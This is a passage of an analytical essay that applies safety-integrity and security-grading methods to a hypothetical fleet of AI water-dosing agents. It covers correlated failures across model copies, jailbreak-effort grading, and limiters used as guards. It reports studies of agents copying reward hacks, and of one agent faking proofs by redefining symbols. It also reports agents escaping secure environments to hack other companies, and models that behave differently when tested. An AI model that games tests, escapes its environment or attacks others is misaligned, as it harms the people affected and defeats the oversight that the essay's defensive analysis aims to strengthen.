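With p = 10⁻³ and β = 5%, the first term is about 10⁻⁶ and the second is 5 × 10⁻⁵. The pair's failure probability is therefore about 50 times the result of simple multiplication, and shared causes account for 98% of its failures. A third limiter would hardly help, because it reduces only the first term. Even a β of 0.1% would double the failure probability of an otherwise independent pair.

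An annex in the IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of Part 6 of the third edition, has scoring tables for estimating β. The method covers only hardware-related common causes, so it gives no β for a mistake in a program or in a model's weights.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Running the same program twice gives no protection against its faults. In the late 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from the same specification and a voter selects the majority answer. The method was expensive, but language models have made extra versions cheap, and people have started experimenting with it again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

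*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. In the experiment, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million inputs. Any disagreement with a thoroughly tested reference program counted as a failure.

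Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. When checking whether three points lay on a line, more than one student forgot that the angle they formed could be 180 degrees as well as zero. That mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did.

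Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several former students objected that the experiment reflected a "casual programming process", with a small programming task and too little testing. In their own study, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs.

Knight and Leveson answered a few years later in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, pointing out that their programs had failed less often than the programs in any of their critics' earlier studies that reported failure rates. They also argued that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because different faults in unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. The critics' study had not tested whether failures were independent. A NASA experiment did test this, on 20 programs developed with a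 method close to the critics' own, and also rejected independence.

The reply is convincing on independence, but the experiment doesn't show that extra versions are useless. A single program failed on average 7 times in 10,000, and a vote among three failed 4 times in 100,000, which is about 17 times better. If the programs had failed independently at the same average rate, the vote would have been nearly 500 times better than a single program. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the benefit may be smaller than the theory predicts, and they acknowledged that other problems might give different results.

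### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Programmers who never speak to each other can still produce programs that fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, provided a model that explains why. As *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains, the central idea is that some inputs are more difficult than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. The chance that two programs, written separately, both fail on a random input is then

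E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E means the average over inputs and Var is the variance, a measure of how much difficulty varies. Simple multiplication gives only the first term. It is correct only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose 1% of sensor readings come from snowmelt, and any program written for the job has a 10% chance of getting such a reading wrong but never fails on others. Each program then fails on 1 reading in 1,000. Two programs written independently both fail on 1% × 10% × 10% = 1 reading in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as multiplying their failure rates would predict, because snowmelt readings are difficult for both.

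The model also implies a remedy, which is to use methods that have difficulty with different inputs. Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the model to programs built in deliberately different ways and shows that this lowers the chance of joint failure. If one method had trouble only with snowmelt and the other only with algae, the two would never fail together, whereas independent methods sometimes would. It is hard to know in advance whether two methods have different weaknesses.

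### Verifying independence

Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish that programs fail independently at the failure rates that matter most. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures are independent, a given pair fails together about once in 10 billion hours. If the true rate of joint failure were once in 10 million hours, 1,000 times higher, a test lasting 100 years would still most likely produce no joint failures, and the programs could be mistaken for independent.

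Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that unreliable programs fail together, but an experiment can't show that very reliable programs don't. Joint failures must be no more frequent than the target failure rate for the whole system, so confirming this takes as much testing as confirming the target directly.

The same problem would arise if a water company tried to shorten its 30-year trial by having two different agents approve every change. The oil and gas industry's limit is one dangerous change in 365 million. If the agents failed independently, they could meet that limit even if each approved a dangerous change once in 19,000 changes. The company could demonstrate that rate with about 57,000 clean changes, which the fleet makes in 14 hours. But it would still need evidence that both agents approve the same dangerous change no more than once in 365 million changes, and getting that evidence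 from operation would take the same 30 years.

### Copies with the same weights

Copies of a model are an extreme case of shared difficulty. If a model always chooses the most likely output, two copies that receive the same input give the same answer, so β is 1 and the second copy adds no protection.

Most AI models choose their outputs partly at random, which helps a little because copies given the same input don't always fail together. If an input leads a model to choose a dangerous dose 10% of the time, two copies given that input will both choose a dangerous dose 1% of the time. The copies fail independently on any one input, but the inputs that are risky for one are also risky for the other. Eckhardt and Lee's model applies here too, with θ as the chance that the AI gives a bad answer to a particular input.

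Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured the effect with ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, that traded on which of two answers to a question was correct. The correlation between two copies' errors, ρ, was 0.70, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. They convert this into an effective number of independent forecasters:

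N_eff = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent ones, and so were 40. No number of copies can be worth more than 1 ÷ ρ.

More randomness reduced the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 without much loss of accuracy. Adding still more reduced it to 0.21, but the model made more mistakes. Giving the copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, cut the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Begin and colleagues also found that preference training, which teaches a model to give answers that people prefer, raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in one small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. Developers use such training to align models, so making each copy better behaved may also make the copies less useful as checks on one another. However, the models were small by current standards, and the questions came from a test about common misconceptions, which probably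 makes shared errors more likely.

Copies at different water plants are less likely to fail together than copies that check the same decision. Each plant has its own river, pipes and operators, so the copies usually receive different inputs. If one copy misjudges a reading, another may not receive a similar one for years. For the fleet, β therefore depends on how often one event puts many plants in the same difficult situation at once.

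### Models from different companies

The water company might instead buy its second agent from a rival supplier. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied how much that would help by comparing the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random guesses among the wrong answers would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

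When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. If the trend continues, buying agents from two leading suppliers will protect less and less against shared mistakes, although both agents will make fewer mistakes overall.

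Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because some wrong answers are tempting to everyone. The source of the agreement hardly matters for safety. If two agents approve the same overdose because the readings are misleading, residents are no better off than if the agents had learned the mistake from the same training data.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, among the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These correlations need more caution because surprising events alone produce correlated errors. If two sensible forecasters both give an event a 20% chance and it happens, both will be wrong in the same direction.

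Choosing models that differ from one another reduces shared errors somewhat. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts by measuring how well a file-compression program could shrink two models' answers together, since answers with a similar structure compress better. Models that differed more by this measure shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, even after allowing for differences in ability and in what the answers meant. In a majority vote, groups of five models chosen this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups chosen at random. This improvement is useful but far smaller than the 100 or 1,000 times that the multiplication in the fourth premise needs.

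### Misbehaviour that spreads between agents

The beta factor assumes that something outside the components makes them fail together. AI agents that read each other's work can also fail because another agent has failed.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and six leading models. Agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. They could report the fault or submit correct code anyway. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test.

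Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheating also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. If two agents each cheated 7% of the time independently, both would cheat in 0.5% of cases. If the second always saw the first's accepted cheating and then cheated 94% of the time, both would cheat in 6.6% of cases, about 13 times as often.

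Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who saw them in the record still cheated. Agents may treat acceptance as permission, or they may copy cheats because the record shows them a method that works. The second explanation would account for why they also copied rejected cheats. A warning from an honest agent worked better than rejection, especially if it came before the system had accepted a cheat.

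Vaid also planted one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Behaviour also differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks involved programming, and Vaid had planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results are better evidence of how easily cheating spreads once it starts than of how often it starts.

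In a DeepMind study, 100 agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent discovered that it could make a conjecture trivially true by redefining the symbols in it. The platform automatically added each accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones while looking for good techniques.

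Evidence from real incidents is harder to interpret. Tieman and Markou cite a 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents coordinated on harmful activity and few refused. But the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that agents that shared ideas on a message board would probably have found it only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. The other agents' messages may therefore have encouraged bad behaviour without causing it.

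If the company keeps a shared log of accepted changes and one dosing agent discovers how to save chemicals by fooling a sensor, the other 999 could copy it. The company could keep the agents' records separate, but they would then also miss each other's good ideas. If it shares the records, Vaid's results suggest removing bad examples altogether, because agents also copy the ones marked as rejected.

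### Ten deaths or ten thousand

Suppose that each of 1,000 plants has a dangerous event once in 10,000 years, and that each event kills ten people in the town the plant serves. The expected number of deaths is one a year, whether the plants fail separately or all together. But separate failures would kill ten people about once every ten years, while a failure of all the plants together would kill 10,000 people about once every 10,000 years.

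If the plants fail independently, an accident somewhere in the fleet kills ten people about once every ten years. If they always fail together, an accident kills 10,000 people about once every 10,000 years. The table compares these two cases, and a third with a β of 5%, with the F-N criterion lines through HSE's limit of one accident that kills 50 or more people every 5,000 years.

| Share of events that hit every plant | Accidents that kill 10 | Accidents that kill 10,000 | Largest excess over the slope −1 line | Largest excess over the slope −2 line |
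|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10 years | None | 100 times | 20 times |
| 5% | 1 in 10.5 years | 1 in 200,000 years | 95 times | 1,000 times |
| 100% | None | 1 in 10,000 years | 100 times | 20,000 times |

A regulator who uses the shallower, risk-neutral line would treat independent and fully correlated plants alike. Under the steeper line, correlation matters more than anything else about the fleet. Even if only one event in 20 is shared, the excess over that line is 50 times as large as with independent plants.

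HSE set its limit for one industrial installation, so applying it to 1,000 plants together is harsh. Judged separately, each plant would have an accident that kills ten people once in 10,000 years, well within the limit of once in 1,000 years. Judging plants separately is reasonable when they fail separately, but much less so when one mistake in a shared set of weights poisons every town on the same day, because that is a single accident with a single cause.

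Correlation also weakens the evidence from the 30-year trial. The company can count 1,000 plants running for 30 years as 30,000 years of experience only if the plants fail independently. If they always fail together, the trial provides only 30 years of evidence about an event that the limit allows once in 10,000 years. Even an agent 100 times worse than the limit would have a 74% chance of completing the trial without an accident. An accident-free record from a large fleet is therefore weak evidence that simultaneous failure, which would kill the most people, is rare enough.

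### One fix for every copy

Shared weights also have an advantage, because once the company finds a mistake, it can correct it in every copy. For example, the unusual combination of sensor readings that the agent always misjudges occurs somewhere in the fleet about twice a week. If the company notices the first accident and stops the agents from acting on that combination within a day, it will usually prevent all the others. If 1,000 plants ran 1,000 different programs, each with its own rare fault, correcting one program would not fix the other 999, and each town might have an accident before the fault in its plant's program was found.

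This works when accidents happen one at a time, someone notices them quickly, and the correction is safe. If the harm took three weeks to notice, the same combination would occur at about six plants before anyone acted. If a storm produced it at every plant in one afternoon, a correction the next day would come too late.

Correcting the problem may also be difficult. The company can quickly switch the agents off or add a rule that blocks a particular dose, but changing the model's weights may alter its behaviour in other situations. An update that reaches every plant overnight can itself be a common cause of failure.

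Installing updates at ten plants first would limit the damage. If a bad update arrived once in 10,000 years and harmed only those plants, it would kill 100 people instead of 10,000, and its frequency would be twice the steeper line's value instead of 20,000 times. But the company would have to wait long enough for the fault to appear. A combination that each plant sees once in ten years would occur about once a year across ten plants, so a trial of a few weeks would probably miss it.

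## Security levels graded by the attacker's capability

A storm that muddies hundreds of rivers can give many copies of the dosing agent the same difficult input by chance, and an attacker could do so on purpose. The fifth premise of the argument for failure-rate thresholds is that nobody is searching for the inputs that cause failure, which excludes such an attack.

Suppose that one input in a billion always leads the agent to make a dangerous change. At 100,000 changes a day, the fleet would receive that input about once in 27 years. The failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per change is nearly three times better than the limit taken from the oil and gas industry. Now suppose that the agent also reads complaints about water quality that customers send from their online accounts, and that somebody discovers a complaint that has this effect. They could send it to all 1,000 plants in an afternoon and cause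 a dangerous change at every one.

The failure rate was accurate for ordinary inputs, but an attacker doesn't pick ordinary inputs. Randomness in the agent's choices would not help much. If the complaint worked only 1 time in 1,000, somebody who sent it 700 times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

Security engineers grade a system by how capable an attacker it can withstand, because even a rare input may be cheap to find. Finding a one-in-a-billion input by random guessing at one cent a try would cost $10 million on average, but attackers search far more efficiently.

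### The four levels of IEC 62443

The IEC leaves detailed security requirements out of IEC 61508 and puts them in IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems. It has four security levels:

| Level | What the system must withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse |
| 2 | Deliberate attack with simple means, few resources and general skills |
| 3 | Deliberate attack with sophisticated means, moderate resources and knowledge of control systems |
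| 4 | As level 3, but with extended resources, such as those of a state |

None of these levels includes a failure rate. Engineers have no records from which to estimate how often a foreign intelligence agency will attack a waterworks.

The IEC has plant owners divide their equipment into zones, joined by communication links called conduits, and set a target level for each. At a water plant, the agent, the chlorine sensor and the dosing valve might form one zone. According to *The ISA/IEC 62443 Approach to Security*, a guide from the chipmaker Microchip, the owner then buys components with a high enough capability level, which is the most protection a component can provide, and checks the level that the finished system has achieved. A controller capable of level 3 might achieve only level 1 if the installers leave the factory password in place. The owner then has to fix the fault or compensate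 for it. Separating target, capability and achieved levels helps to avoid the confusion that Redmill found in the phrase "SIL 3 pump".

Engineers also rate seven areas separately. Genorma, a catalogue of standards, lists them as identification and authentication, use control, system integrity, data confidentiality, restricted data flow, timely response to events, and resource availability. The water company might choose level 3 for system integrity but level 1 for data confidentiality, because chlorine readings need little secrecy.

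These areas mostly concern who can reach a system and what they may do there. The customer in the example has a valid account and permission to complain. Input checks belong under system integrity. A program can easily check that a chlorine reading lies within a plausible range, but checking whether a paragraph of ordinary English will mislead a model is much harder.

### Scoring the difficulty of an attack

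Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products, scores the difficulty of an attack. Evaluators award points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment that the attack requires. A variant for smartcards scores finding an attack separately from using it. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) explains that the scores are separate because using an attack may take far less work once somebody has published a script on the internet.

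The table shows the range of points for each factor, from O'Donoghue (2026), *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*. It leaves out two factors that would score zero in the examples below.

| Factor | Finding the attack | Using it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 (under a day) to 6 (over four months) | 3 to 10 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 7 (multiple experts) | 0 to 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 9 (highly sensitive) | 0 to 5 |
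| Access | 0 (fewer than 10 samples) to 3 (100 or more) | 0 to 6 |
| Equipment | 1 (standard, under €10,000) to 7 (several custom-built tools) | 2 to 8 |

Evaluators add up the points for each attack. A product whose easiest attack totals 16 to 20 resists attackers with "basic" potential. The next bands are "enhanced-basic" (21 to 24), "moderate" (25 to 30) and "high" (31 or more). A product whose easiest attack totals less than 16 gets no rating.

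Suppose that a team of experts needs more than four months to find the complaint that misleads the dosing agent, using public information and ordinary computers. Finding it scores 6 + 7 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 14. If every use required the same team and another four months, using it would score 10 + 6 + 0 + 0 + 2 = 18, and the total of 32 would give the agent the highest rating. But if the team posts the complaint online and anyone can paste it into a form, finding it still scores 14 while using it scores only 3 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 2 = 5. The total falls to 19, which is "basic".

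A rating also covers attackers only up to a given capability. FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, guidance from a Swedish government agency, explains that an evaluation against basic attackers does not consider attacks that need moderate potential or more. A product that passes may still be easy for a stronger attacker to compromise.

O'Donoghue, who chairs a group of attack experts at the standards body GlobalPlatform, thinks people apply the smartcard method where it was never meant to be used. One weakness is that it hardly accounts for attacks with several parts. A successful attack on the protected area of a phone's processor combined four vulnerabilities, and finding each one rated only 6 to 8 points.

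O'Donoghue also points out that smartcards often share a secret key, so extracting it from one card breaks a whole class of cards, and that many cards can't receive updates. Connected devices usually have their own keys and get regular patches. The dosing agents are like smartcards with a shared key in that an input that defeats one copy will probably defeat all 1,000, but the company can update them, as with connected devices.

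### Protecting the weights from theft

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, applied the same approach to AI in *Securing AI Model Weights*. It defined five classes of attacker and a security level to match each:

| Level | Attackers that the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
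| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist organisations with ample resources, and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups, in operations they can run more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations |

These levels do not line up with those of IEC 62443, so SL3 is not the same as level 3 in the earlier table.

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. The experts rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker. RAND then assigned each defence to the lowest security level at which attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it guards against. The scores describe a single operation, so if a company faces many attempts, its level understates the danger.

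RAND's levels cover only theft of a model's weights, not misuse of the model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring, and no later patch will reach the stolen copy. The thief also avoids the cost of training. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, whereas running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Someone who misuses a model through its normal interface doesn't have the weights, so the developer can still monitor them, block them and change the model.

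But how hard the dosing agent is to mislead depends partly on how well the company's supplier guards the weights. Somebody who stole them could search for a harmful complaint on their own computers, with no limit on attempts and nobody watching, and then send it to the real plants.

AI companies' policies generally match security measures to capability thresholds, and RAND proposed its levels as a rough guide to those measures. RAND's later *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapts the levels to research ideas, which are harder to guard because an employee can reveal one in a short conversation. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn the top level into requirements for data centres.

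It is harder to say what level any company has reached. *Security*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, offers only the speaker's personal estimate, because nobody had stated the levels publicly. OpenAI says that it introduced stricter isolation and encrypted the saved copies of GPT-6 Astra during development. These precautions are sensible, but listing them does not establish which attackers they would stop.

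### Grading a deployment by expert effort

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model ignore its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of forbidden requests. For misuse, the equivalent of a security level would be the effort, measured in hours or money, that experts need to find a universal jailbreak.

Several organisations have published such figures:

| Source | Target | Effort to find a jailbreak |
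|---|---|---|
| AISI, first of two models released six months apart | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| AISI, second model | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| Davies, December 2025 | One model, biological misuse | 5 hours |
| Davies, December 2025 | The same model, other harmful content | 10 minutes |
| The Star, May 2026 | OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, hacking advice | About 6 hours |
| FAR.AI, July 2026 | Grok 4.5, chemical, biological and cyber attacks | $58 |
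| FAR.AI, July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the same | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |

The first two rows come from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The 40-fold increase followed heavy investment in extra layers of protection. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did. But AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and the jailbroken models answered almost as accurately as models without safeguards.

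Progress was also uneven. The middle rows report tests by the AISI red team, which Davies leads, and come from Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, and The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Davies found that a model could be well defended against one kind of request and almost undefended against another. A grade therefore has to be tied to a particular harm, much as a SIL is tied to a particular safety function. More capable models were not noticeably harder to jailbreak. AISI found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness, and concluded that robustness depended on how much work companies put into their defences.

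FAR.AI's prices come from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which describes a test of four models with the same automated toolkit and several hundred thousand prompts. The test counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The prices assume a low-effort attacker, and for some models an expert could find about ten times as many jailbreaks. An estimate of $14,000 therefore doesn't rule out a skilled tester succeeding in an afternoon.

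The best defences clearly improved between 2024 and 2025. The six hours in May 2026 and the seven in the earlier test aren't directly comparable because the models and requests differed, so the slightly lower figure doesn't show that defences got worse. The latest company results are encouraging. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

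That last result is a failure rate, though, so it has the weakness described at the start of this section. The 8.5% of attempts that succeeded might have done so by luck, or they might be a few attacks that succeed every time. An attacker who knows which attacks work can ignore the other 91.5%. To turn the result into a grade, OpenAI would have to report how long a skilled person needed to find an attack that works.

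The published efforts look small on the smartcard scale. If a team of experts finds a jailbreak within a day, using public information and ordinary equipment, finding it scores 1 + 7 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 9, where 7 is the maximum for expertise. If a layman can then use it within a day, that adds 5, and the total of 14 is too low for any rating. The scale was designed for chips, so a score of 14 doesn't prove that a chatbot is dangerous. But even after a 40-fold improvement, seven hours of such work would not earn a smartcard the lowest grade.

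### How a grade can lapse

A security grade can become wrong without any change to the system if somebody finds a better attack. PLCnext's *Security levels*, a guide for users of industrial controllers, therefore tells operators to improve their defences whenever a new method of attack appears.

AI makes this problem worse because it can supply the expertise that attackers used to lack. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated way to produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found an unknown flaw in a widely used database and wrote a working attack on it. By December, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten AISI's hardest hacking exercise, according to *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026).

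In the worked example, the attack that needed a team of experts for every use scored 32. If a layman with an AI model could do the experts' work in the same time, the attack would lose its 13 points for expertise and score 19. The agent would drop from the highest rating to "basic" with no change to its weights. If AI also cut the time to under a day, the score would fall to 7. O'Donoghue lists AI agents as a new topic for the people who set these scores.

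Nevo, who led RAND's work on model weights, makes the same point about theft in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* and expects AI to strengthen attackers with few resources. If so, it will become harder to infer an attacker's skill from their budget, and attacker classes based on both will need frequent revision. A price such as FAR.AI's is a better measure in this case than a count of expert hours, because it can include the cost of running an AI attacker, but it would still need updating whenever models became cheaper or better.

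### Making repeated use expensive

Developers can reasonably argue that a published jailbreak may not keep working, because they can patch the model, ban accounts and watch for suspicious requests. The Star reports that AISI gives its findings to the companies, which then try to fix the vulnerabilities.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could include these defences in an estimate of risk. A red team tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many answers each member obtains against the hours spent. To account for bans, the developer adds the time that a separate team needed to get a new account past the identity checks, because actually banning the testers would waste their time. It then combines the result with estimates of how long novices would persist and how likely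 they would be to succeed. If the extra risk exceeds a preset threshold, the developer does not release the model.

A simplified version for the water company shows how much the defences could matter. Suppose 200 people a year try to mislead the dosing agent. All are willing to spend an hour on it, half would spend two hours, a tenth would spend ten, and so on. Suppose also that a tester would have been banned five times during seven hours of work, and that getting each new account takes eight hours. The total effort is then 7 + 5 × 8 = 47 hours.

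| Defences and sharing | Successful attackers per year |
|---|---|
| A jailbreak takes under an hour to find | 200 |
| It takes 7 hours, and nobody shares one | 29 |
| It takes 7 hours, and the first one becomes public and is never fixed | Nearly 200 |
| It takes 7 hours, and each one becomes public but the company fixes it within a day | About 42 |
| It takes 47 hours because of bans, and nobody shares one | 4 |

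Publication removes almost all the benefit of the extra effort, and quick patching restores most of it. In this example, bans help even more than a harder model would on its own. These numbers depend on how persistent the attackers are, which is the least certain input. Clymer and colleagues would get theirs by surveying experts, and would keep the red team working after release so the developer could respond before the risk crossed the threshold.

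How well the reply works depends on how many times an attacker has to succeed. Clymer and colleagues consider novices who spend more than two weeks on a project to cause large-scale harm. They need many answers, so a ban or a patch on the third day could stop the project. Someone who wants to poison a town through the dosing agent needs only one dangerous change. If they sent the same complaint to every plant at once, a patch the next morning would protect only against the next attacker, and the four successes in the last row would still be unacceptable.

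None of this works for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A user can remove the refusals and switch off any monitoring, and the developer can't patch copies on other people's computers. Davies found such models about 15 times easier to compromise. Attackers who only want dangerous information can also switch to the weakest model available, so one company's good safeguards may just send them elsewhere. This is less of a problem for the water company, because an attacker has to defeat the specific agent running its plants.

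### The model as an insider

A misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, would already be inside the system, unlike the human outsiders considered so far. The dosing agent has passwords, knows the plant's routines and controls the valve. In security terms, it most resembles a disgruntled employee with the skills of a professional hacker.

RAND leaves insiders out of SL2 but warns that they are one of the biggest risks at that level. SL3 deals with them mainly by giving fewer people access to the weights, restricting what those people can do, and adding a second independent layer of security. The water company can restrict its agent in similar ways, but it can't remove the agent's access to dosing, because dosing is the agent's job.

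Some evidence suggests that the comparison is more than a thought experiment. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, recount that agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. These cases don't establish that the agents had lasting goals of their own, but that makes little difference to a company that gets hacked.

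An AI insider would be worse than a human one in some ways. The threat of prison may deter an employee, but it is unclear what would deter a model. Disgruntled employees also tend to act alone, whereas 1,000 copies with the same weights might all misbehave in the same circumstances. But a company can record everything an agent does, replay its decisions and give it narrower permissions than a human employee would accept. OpenAI says it monitors the full record of Astra's internal work, including its reasoning. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) proposes giving each agent its own identity, a responsible owner and only the permissions its task needs, with controls outside the model to enforce them.

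A grade based on jailbreak effort measures how hard it is to talk a well-behaved model into doing harm, so it would not measure this danger. If the dosing agent were already inclined to make a dangerous change, nobody would have to persuade it. The hours a red team had spent trying would be irrelevant, and the company's protection would depend on what the agent was able to do. Clymer and colleagues also state that their argument assumes the model behaves in the evaluation as it will in use, and a model that recognises tests might not.

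## Giving the integrity level to a safeguard around the AI

A company can limit what an AI agent can do by putting a simpler device between the agent and whatever it controls. Engineers call this device a guard, and the limiter at each water plant is an example.

IEC 61508 suits this arrangement because a SIL belongs to a safety function, not to the equipment that makes the function necessary. In a furnace, for example, the function that cuts off the fuel has the SIL. The definitions that ISO/IEC reprints separate the equipment and its control system from the safety-related system that brings them to a safe state. The dosing agent is part of the control system, so the company can treat it as another source of danger and give the SIL to the limiter.

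### Sizing the limiter

Suppose the agent makes a dangerous change, here meaning an overdose, once in 100,000 changes. At 36,500 changes a year, the limiter at each plant has to act 0.365 times a year, or about once in three years. If the company tolerates 10⁻⁴ poisonings per plant per year, the figure borrowed from oil and gas, then

PFD = 10⁻⁴ ÷ 0.365 ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁴

The limiter may fail once in about 3,650 demands, which is SIL 3.

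The agent itself needs no SIL. It makes about 4 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous changes an hour, four times the maximum rate even for SIL 1. The company only has to know roughly how often the agent will need to be stopped. The table shows how the requirement on the limiter changes with the agent's failure rate, and how long the whole fleet would have to run without a dangerous change to support that rate with 95% confidence.

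| Agent's dangerous changes | Demands on each limiter per year | Requirement on the limiter | Clean trial of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.65 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ failures an hour (SIL 3) | 7 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.365 | PFD 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ (SIL 3) | 3 days |
| 1 in a million | 0.0365 | PFD 2.7 × 10⁻³ (SIL 2) | 30 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.00365 | PFD 2.7 × 10⁻² (SIL 1) | 300 days |
| 1 in 365 million | 0.0001 | No limiter needed | 30 years |

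With a SIL 3 limiter, the company needs a three-day trial instead of a 30-year one. It can also run the trial with the limiters fitted, so they protect residents if the agent makes a dangerous change.

The company still has to show that the limiter works, but engineers know how to do that. The valve that was tested yearly and had a PFD of 0.0044 would fail 16 times as often as allowed. Two such valves, tested every six months and with 5% of their failures due to a common cause, together have a PFD of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. That leaves more than half the allowance for the sensor and the controller.

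Mistakes in the limiter's design are harder to deal with. In its 2025 draft of Part 1, the IEC concedes that nobody can generally quantify the probability of systematic failures, but it lets a company claim that a safety function meets its numerical target once the company has met all the standard's requirements. Bishop's 200,000-line program is a good reason to distrust this convention for large software. But a limiter needs very little software, or none if it is hard-wired, so reviewers can examine all of it.

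A three-day trial in August provides little evidence about how the agent handles snowmelt, so the error rate estimated from it may be wrong. The limiters make such a mistake much easier to discover. If the agent errs once in 100,000 changes, a limiter trips somewhere in the fleet about once a day. If the true rate is ten times higher, limiters trip about ten times a day, and the company will notice within days. Without limiters, the company would learn of the higher rate from hospitals treating the people harmed.

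### When the agent errs more often

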